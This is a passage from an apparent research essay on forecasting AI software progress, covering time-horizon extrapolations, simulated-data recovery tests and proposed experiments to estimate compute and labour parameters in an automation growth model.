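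Time horizons raise a similar problem. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to Kwa, changing this parameter can move the model's forecast of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The next table compares published horizons up to February 2026 with two simple curves in calendar time. In the first curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and in the second, every doubling takes 5.5 months.

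| | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 4 min | 40 min | 3 h | 12 h | |
| Faster doublings | 4 min | 54 min | 3.5 h | 12 h | mid-2027 |
| Constant doublings | 4 min | 55 min | 2.5 h | 5.3 h | early 2030 |

Both curves fit o1 and GPT-5 about equally well. The constant curve is well below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, but the 95 percent interval for that estimate extends down to 5.3 hours. The error in this one measurement therefore leaves a gap of two and a half years between the dates when the two curves reach a horizon of 2,000 hours (about one working year).

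### Testing recovery before the fit

As with any simulator, an analyst can find such problems by fitting artificial records generated from known parameters before she fits the real one. For an AI growth model, she should generate records from both settings in the first table, even if her prior excludes one. She should then delete everything nobody observed, such as f before 2025, and give the remaining figures the dates, gaps and measurement errors of the real record.

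After each fit, the analyst compares the posterior with both the prior and the true parameter values. She also runs the fitted simulator forward and compares its forecasts with the true continuation, because a fit can get the forecast right and the parameters wrong, or the reverse. With Kwa's model, for example, the date of 99 percent automation might be roughly right even when α is not. If the posterior for a parameter is as wide as the prior in every trial, the real record will not narrow it either, and she can publish forecasts for several fixed values of that parameter.

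A rough calculation suggests what the test would find for α. Suppose she has ten yearly measurements of software's growth rate, each with an error of 20 percent, and that the logarithm of labour typically strays 0.1 from its trend. Even if she knew ζ and β, the standard error of α would be about

0.2 / (√10 × 0.1) = 0.63

That is nearly as large as the difference between the compute-heavy and labour-heavy values. To reduce it to 0.2, she would need a hundred years of data or swings in labour about three times as large.

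The test should also include artificial data from a rival simulator. In one such simulator, near-frontier experiments and researchers are perfect complements (σ = 0), and training compute grows by 2.5 percent for every 1 percent rise in the relative wage. Research compute per researcher then also grows by 2.5 percent. An analyst who fits the raw-compute model to these data will estimate σ at 2.5 and wrongly conclude that the inputs are strong substitutes, and more data from the same process would only make her more certain of this.

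### Data that would separate the parameters

A sudden change in the supply of chips would help greatly to distinguish the compute-heavy setting from the labour-heavy one. If growth in computing power fell from 2.6-fold to 1.3-fold a year while hiring continued as before, then after one year software would be improving 2.9-fold a year under the compute-heavy setting and 4.6-fold under the labour-heavy one. Published estimates of software progress already range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year, so the analyst would need to use the same measure before and after the change. She would also have to check that the laboratories had not moved chips from customers to research.

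Researchers can run experiments without waiting for a shortage. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Because this is expensive, they also propose using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

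| Change | Compute-heavy | Labour-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 1.09 times as fast | 1.74 |
| Twice the computing power | 1.84 | 1.07 |
| Both | 2.00 | 1.87 |

The answers would also be evidence about σ. In Kwa's equation, the third factor is the product of the first two. A third factor larger than that product indicates complements, and a smaller one indicates substitutes. Managers' guesses may be poor, but a real experiment would easily detect the gap between 1.09 and 1.74. If progress typically varied by a factor of 1.6 between similar teams, about 20 teams with extra researchers and 20 without would be enough to detect this gap.

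No short experiment can measure β, because it describes how research gets harder over years of progress. But once we know α and ζ from experiments, we can use the steady-growth equation to calculate β from the historical record, even though the record alone cannot separate the parameters.

Randomised studies of how much AI speeds up individual researchers would help to measure f, and repeating them as AI improves would give v, the speed of automation. Kwa also suggests giving older AI models the tasks that people now hand to newer ones. These studies have to measure both the time saved on tasks and the overall pace of research, because in Kwa's equation the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to f = 0.49 if α is 0.8 and to f = 0.99 if α is 0.12.

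Comparing laboratories with different resources could help tell the settings apart. If two laboratories had equal staff and equally good software, the one with three times the computing power should progress 2.6 times as fast under the compute-heavy setting and 1.1 times as fast under the labour-heavy one. In practice, the better laboratory tends to attract both money and talent, and each learns from the other's published work. Whitfill and Wu allow for lasting differences between their four laboratories, but they are then left mostly with changes over a period in which the inputs rose together.

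Heavy automation would break that pattern, because AI labour can grow much faster than human staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. To use such a change, an analyst would need to know how much the company spends on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this spending.

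The two settings' predictions would diverge quickly after a full handover to AI. Six months in, with chips fixed, software would be improving about 3-fold a year under the compute-heavy setting and 11-fold under the labour-heavy one. But either rate could also mean the equation no longer held, because economists have tested such laws mainly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year.
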